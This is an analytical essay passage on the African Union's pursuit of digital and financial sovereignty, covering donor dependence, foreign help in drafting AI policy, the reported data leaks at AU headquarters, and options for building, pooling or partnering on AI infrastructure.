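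Autonomous weapons and other military AI lie outside both bodies, because the final compact applies only to "the non-military domain". This is a serious gap for Africa. The strategy warned that AI systems could wrongly predict a conflict and then help to cause it, as each side responds to the other's preparations. It called for an expert group on AI, peace and security, and noted that African countries had so far played only a limited part in the international talks. Within the AU, military AI falls to the Peace and Security Council, which Youssouf addressed on AI in his first days as Commission chair. The council had already dealt with the AU's common position on international law in cyberspace, so it is a more plausible place than a digital ministry to agree a common position on military AI.

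## Dependence on outside money and technology

In his last two speeches to the AU's heads of state, Faki turned to money and follow-through. In February 2025, he told them that an independent organisation that guards African freedom and sovereignty "cannot be built on the funding of others" (translated, like his other French quotations in this section). He found it paradoxical that they kept creating new AU bodies without worrying about how to pay for them. Earlier that week, he had told the foreign ministers that the funding gap weighed on the AU's "independence of decision", according to SenePlus' *Moussa Faki Mahamat alerte sur l'impact du déficit de financement*.

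He did not explain how outside money reduces independence, but it could do so even if donors give no orders. If a donor pays for one programme and not another, the first goes ahead, and officials who hope for another grant have a reason not to annoy the donor.

The AU depends on outside money. Donors fund nearly 70% of its $650 million budget, or about $450 million, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *African Union pushes for funding reforms as donor dependence persists*. The 2025 budget relied on "International Partners" for all $52.9 million of its peace operations funding, according to Amani Africa's *African Union's financing envoy calls for financing sovereignty*, although member states were supposed to pay a quarter. The Sudanese-British billionaire Mo Ibrahim mocked the resulting attitude to donors, saying, "You call them colonisers, but when they give you money, they're partners."

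As a remedy, African leaders agreed in Kigali in 2016 that each country would put a 0.2% levy on imports to cover the AU's operating budget. Only 17 of the 55 member states have introduced it, according to The Eastleigh Voice. Faki said the AU's Peace Fund, by contrast, had passed its target of $400 million. But the wider funding problem continued after he left office. In 2026 the chair of the Executive Council, Burundi's foreign minister Edouard Bizimana, was still urging governments to pay more to preserve Africa's decision-making autonomy, SABC News' *AU calls for united response to crises* reported. That November the Council held an extraordinary session in Accra to examine another report on the AU's financing, according to allAfrica (2026).

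### Decisions that nobody carries out

The levy is also an example of Faki's other complaint, that AU decisions are not carried out. In February 2024 he told the heads of state that 93% of the decisions made from 2021 to 2023 had not been implemented. He blamed an "unbridled tendency" to take decisions "without real political will to apply them", according to the text in Financial Afrik, and said that governments and regional blocs habitually ignored or openly violated AU decisions. He asked whether there was still any point in ending meetings with decisions.

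Faki gave no source or method for the 93%, and the figure depends heavily on what counts as implementation. A decision that asks 55 governments to change their laws might count as unimplemented because a few are late. The figure also suited the Commission, since it put the blame on governments. Still, a rate half as high would be alarming, and the levy shows that even a decision the AU's independence depends on can go unimplemented.

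More African money would not solve this by itself. A government can pay its AU contribution in full and still ignore the AU's policy on data. This matters for the Continental AI Strategy, which leaves most of the work to national governments.

Faki's answer was moderate self-reliance. He said in the same speech that Africa must count on its own intellectual strengths and "the genius of its peoples", but could develop only through a solid relationship with the rest of the world. He also wanted the AU to rethink its international partnerships, which he called a major constraint on its work, though he did not say how.

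### Does the argument cover technology?

Faki did not apply this argument to technology in either speech. He mentioned AI once in 2025, in the passage on education, and then praised strategies developed with outside partners such as UNICEF and UNESCO at a 2024 education conference in Mauritania. He did not complain about the outside help.

Faki Mahamat had good opportunities to raise reliance on foreign technology with foreign governments, but he did not mention it in his speech at the Italy–Africa summit in January 2024. *Discours de S.E. Moussa Faki Mahamat* (Faki Mahamat, 2024) set out two principles for partnership, that the AU chooses its partners freely, without joining a bloc, and that both sides benefit. He listed "technological challenges" among Africa's difficulties and digitalisation among its priorities. He also told his hosts that Africans would have liked to be consulted on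 the Mattei Plan, Italy's investment plan for the continent.

In Beijing that September, he praised Chinese projects in infrastructure, agriculture and energy and endorsed three of China's global initiatives, according to Xinhua's *Partnership action plans demonstrate China's commitment to modernization of Global South* (2024). The summary contains no warning about technological dependence either, but Xinhua is China's state news agency and would have had little reason to report one.

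Extending Faki's argument to technology is therefore a fair inference, but the two kinds of dependence differ. A donor can stop paying, and a company that runs a network or cloud service can likewise stop providing it, but the company may also be able to see what passes through its equipment. It also becomes harder to replace as more offices rely on it.

*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa's Prosperity and Collaboration*, an account from the AU's infrastructure programme, PIDA, reports that Selma Malika Haddadi, the Commission's deputy chair, said in 2025 that Africa has close to a fifth of the world's people but 1% of its computing capacity for AI. At the same event, Lerato Mataboge, the infrastructure commissioner, put Africa's share of the world's AI talent at 3%. These are officials' round numbers, but even if Africa's true share of computing were several times higher,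 it would still be far below its share of population.

If every member state introduced the import levy, Faki's main remedy, the AU could pay its own staff and run more of its own programmes. This would help it write its own rules and negotiate for itself, but it could not buy the continent's data centres, so Africa would still depend on outside money and technology. The United Arab Emirates' pledge of $1 billion for AI in Africa is larger than the AU's whole budget.

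### Who helped to write the digital texts

The AU wrote its digital policies with outside technical support, from Germany's GIZ for the African Digital Compact and from UNESCO for the Continental AI Strategy. This looks awkward by Faki's standard, since he called in the Compact for Africa to speak with a unified voice.

Technical support can range from paying for a meeting room to writing the first draft, so it does not imply that Germany or UNESCO decided the content of the texts. African ministers could amend the texts or refuse to adopt them, and one would not expect a European donor to suggest some of the content, such as the emphasis on state sovereignty in the Compact's guidance for negotiators.

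But formal approval does not rule out outside influence. Whoever helps with a draft may suggest the experts, supply the models to copy and leave out options that no one else thinks of. Ministers with few technical staff are less likely to notice these omissions. A reasonable test is whether the AU could have written a competent text without the help, or rejected the advice and still finished the text. The Compact's reliance on an out-of-date UN proposal suggests a shortage of people to check drafts, which is a more ordinary problem than foreign control.

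The conflict of interest is clearer when the help comes from a company. In February 2026, after Faki had left, the Commission signed a memorandum with Google to build Africa's "sovereign digital capacity". The agreement includes cooperation on cloud infrastructure, skills and "responsible AI frameworks", according to the African Union (2026). Google also announced AI training for African public officials and offered free access to its Gemini Pro model.

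Africans may well benefit from all of this, particularly from tools that work in Amharic and other local languages. Yet Google sells the products that African AI rules would cover, and it will help train some of the officials who may write or apply those rules. Germany has commercial interests too, but GIZ does not sell AI models. The AU could reduce the problem by publishing what each partner contributed to a policy and by getting advice from people with no product to sell.

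### The data at the headquarters

Faki faced the question of technological dependence most directly in January 2018, when the French newspaper *Le Monde* reported that the computer systems at the AU's headquarters in Addis Ababa had been leaking data. China had paid for and built the $200 million headquarters, which opened in 2012.

Citing anonymous AU sources, *Le Monde* reported that AU technicians noticed in January 2017 that data traffic peaked between midnight and 2 a.m., when the building was almost empty, according to Mail & Guardian's *How China spied on the African Union's computers* (2018). The report said the technicians then discovered that the contents of the AU's computers had been going to servers in Shanghai since 2012. DW's *China calls AU spying report 'preposterous'* (2018) quoted the Chinese envoy Kuang Weilin calling the story "preposterous and absurd". Anonymous AU sources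 also spoke to the Financial Times, according to *African Union Renews Huawei Alliance After Allegations of Spying*.

Faki's response hardened quickly. When the AU summit closed that month, he said he had seen "no evidence of espionage in the building" (Hong Kong Free Press, 2018). In Beijing in early February, alongside foreign minister Wang Yi, he spoke of "totally false allegations". He said the AU "doesn't process secret defence dossiers" and that he could not see why China would offer such a building and then spy on it (Africanews, *AU has no secret files, nothing for China to spy on*, 2018). He was there to discuss closer cooperation, according to The Citizen's *African Union head calls China spying report 'lies'*, which made the visit a poor occasion to accuse his hosts.

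Neither of his arguments is convincing. The AU mediates in wars and prepares negotiating positions, and a common position is worth much less if the other side already knows where the AU will give way. A government that wanted to eavesdrop on the AU would have a good reason to offer it a building. *Le Monde*'s report may still be wrong, since its sources were anonymous and China denied the story. But the newspaper also reported that the AU had replaced its servers. If that is true, the AU's technicians took the risk more seriously than its chair did in public.

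The AU kept working with Huawei, the Chinese company that had installed much of the building's communications infrastructure, according to Quartz's *Huawei, African Union sign deal to boost 5G, AI, cloud computing*. The Commission had signed an agreement with Huawei in January 2015, before Faki took office, to build on their existing cooperation, according to the African Union's *AUC signs MoU with Huawei for Partnership on ICT* (2015). In 2019, during his first term, they signed another covering broadband, connected devices, cloud computing, 5G and AI.

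A Huawei vice president said that the AU had since audited its entire IT system and that the findings contradicted press reports, according to Africanews' *Africa further embraces China's Huawei as it battles Trump onslaught* (2019). This is a supplier's account of its customer's audit, so it should count for less than the audit itself. But a report that data went to Shanghai doesn't show that Huawei knew about it.

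A second case followed in 2020. Acting on a tip from Japanese researchers, AU staff found that suspected Chinese hackers were using servers in a basement to steal footage from the AU's security cameras, according to an internal memo described in Reuters' *Suspected Chinese hackers stole camera footage from African Union* (2020). The memo mentioned "a huge volume of traffic", but nobody knows exactly how much the hackers took. China denied involvement, as Chan noted in *African Union headquarters hack (2020)*. This evidence is firmer than in the first case because it includes an AU document. It also weakens Faki's claim that there was nothing worth spying on, since the hackers evidently considered the footage worth stealing.

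### Youssouf says it aloud

Faki's successor, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, linked technology to sovereignty at an AI summit in Kigali in April 2025, a few weeks into the job. *African Union Champions AI for Africa's Socioeconomic Transformation* (2025), a report by Ethiopia's state news agency, ENA, paraphrases him as saying that African AI should serve "technological sovereignty".

He was more specific a year later at a conference of African finance ministers in Tangier. He named energy, transport infrastructure and financing as the bottlenecks to internet access, and said that "Achieving digital sovereignty means fixing these foundations", according to the African Union (2026). With external financing shrinking, he said, "self-reliance is no longer optional", and Africa would have to mobilise its own money, including pension funds, and create attractive, well-regulated markets.

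This is close to Faki's argument about money, but Youssouf applied it to investment in the continent as well as to the AU's budget. Pension funds are a more plausible source of money for data centres than an import levy, because they hold savings that they must invest. They also have a duty to pensioners, who would bear the loss if a data centre failed to find customers or a reliable electricity supply. Youssouf's mention of well-regulated markets suggests he knew that patriotism would not be enough to persuade the funds to invest.

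Faki's successor has also inherited the problem of follow-through. In June 2026, he said that people would judge Agenda 2063 by delivery, not by the quality of its plans, according to the African Union.

Timing partly explains the contrast between the two men. Youssouf took office after the AU had adopted its AI strategy, and he made these remarks at meetings about AI or the digital divide. His language is clearer than Faki's, but it leaves the difficult part of digital sovereignty unresolved. Digital sovereignty requires reliable electricity, but a country can have plenty of it and still run its government on software that it cannot inspect or replace. The Commission signed its agreement with Google under Youssouf.

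### Build, pool or partner

Africans who think the continent is too dependent disagree about what to do. *Africa Pushes for Data Sovereignty and Digital Independence* (allAfrica, 2026) reported that officials and technology leaders at a roundtable during the Tangier conference argued for "sovereign data", which Africans would store, process and govern within the continent. The researcher Yves Kokou wants more than control over data, and argued that African countries should not settle for consuming AI or even for producing data (Whitehead, 2026, *'Not Even a Producer of Data'*).

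Local infrastructure can bring jobs and skills, and it puts the machines within reach of African courts. But it does not guarantee control. In the headquarters affair, the AU's computers were in its own building in Addis Ababa, and the data still left. Control depends more on who configures the system, who holds the passwords and encryption keys, and whether the owner has staff who would notice an unusual peak in traffic at midnight.

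Zambia's government wants to set up a national AI data centre with Huawei, which will also help bring AI and cloud services into public institutions, according to Telecoms Chamber's *Zambia partners with Huawei to bring AI and cloud services into government* (2026). The data would be stored in Zambia, but the country's control over it would depend on the contract and on its own engineers.

A second group wants countries to pool their resources. Haddadi has called for regional computing hubs and cross-border digital infrastructure. Tabani Moyo, who directs the Media Institute of Southern Africa, argued in the institute's *Repurpose AU for the digital economy* (2025) that no country could achieve digital sovereignty alone. He thought the legal cases brought against technology platforms in Nigeria, South Africa and Senegal would carry more weight with the continent's 1.5 billion people behind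 them.

Sharing large AI data centres makes economic sense, because many African countries could not keep one busy alone but a region might. Agreeing on which countries host them is politically harder. According to Mataboge, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt received more than 83% of the continent's funding for AI start-ups in the first quarter of 2025. If the same four countries host the shared centres, the others will depend on them instead of on American or Chinese technology companies. They might prefer that, but they would want guarantees about access and privacy, and they would need their neighbours to honour them. Faki has said that 93% of African Union decisions from 2021 to 2023 were not implemented, so such guarantees might not be kept.

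The third option is to work openly with foreign companies and bargain for better terms. These companies have adopted the language of sovereignty. At a technology fair in Cape Town in November 2026, Zhang Ming of the Chinese state-owned group CICT said that Chinese firms should be reliable partners that respect Africa's "digital sovereignty", and that their experience could reduce computing costs, according to Xinhua's *Chinese firms eye partnership in Africa's digital future* (2026). Zhang was promoting Chinese firms, but his point about costs is serious. Africa has 1% of the world's computing capacity, so its hospitals and schools would wait a long time for an entirely African alternative.

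This third option fits Faki's principles best, since he wanted Africa to choose its partners freely and not isolate itself. Those principles also suggest, though he did not say so, that a government is free to choose a supplier only if it can also leave. Quartz reported that Huawei had built about 70% of Africa's 4G networks. A government that bought most of its network from one company has little leverage over the next contract. It would have more with open technical standards, a second supplier and data it can move to another provider.

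The three approaches can be combined, and probably have to be. A country might keep its most sensitive records at home, share a regional hub for research and buy ordinary office software from abroad. To do so, it has to decide which data is sensitive, which is more useful than declaring sovereignty. The choice also affects the first two parts of Faki's case. In *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, Spiniello (2026) observed of the background to the UN's first AI dialogue that countries with less AI capacity have had limited ability to shape the international discussion. Better representation will therefore not help a country much if it knows the technology only as a customer.

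### Sovereignty for whom?

These remedies mostly give power to governments, some of which are a danger to their own citizens. Freeing such a government from outside interference does not protect its citizens from it. A state that keeps all its data within its borders can protect it from foreign spies, but can also search it for the names of journalists and opposition supporters. MERICS's *African networks, smartphones*, an analysis from a German institute that studies China, warned that Chinese technology in Africa could make oppression through surveillance easier. American or African technology could be used in the same way if the law allowed it.

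Moyo's proposal contains a reply, since he wants the AU to build its digital policy on its existing institutions, including the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights and the African Court. Sovereignty would then include a place where citizens could challenge their own state. Defenders of digital sovereignty can add that foreign control does not protect citizens either, because a company abroad may misuse personal data or hand it to a government, and its African users may have no practical way to sue.

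The reply holds only if governments obey these institutions, and Faki complained that they routinely ignore the AU. Moyo conceded that the system is slow but argued for persisting with it. Attaching conditions to the infrastructure would be a more immediate safeguard. For example, before a government moves its records into a national data centre, the law could require a judge's approval for searches and give an independent regulator the right to inspect the logs.

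Faki came close to this subject once, in his farewell speech. He told the heads of state that "new forms of communication" were making young Africans' voices louder, and that the young constantly accused their leaders of being out of step with them. He said they wanted an Africa "sovereign in its policies and its choices". He did not consider what would happen if a government used its digital sovereignty to suppress those voices.
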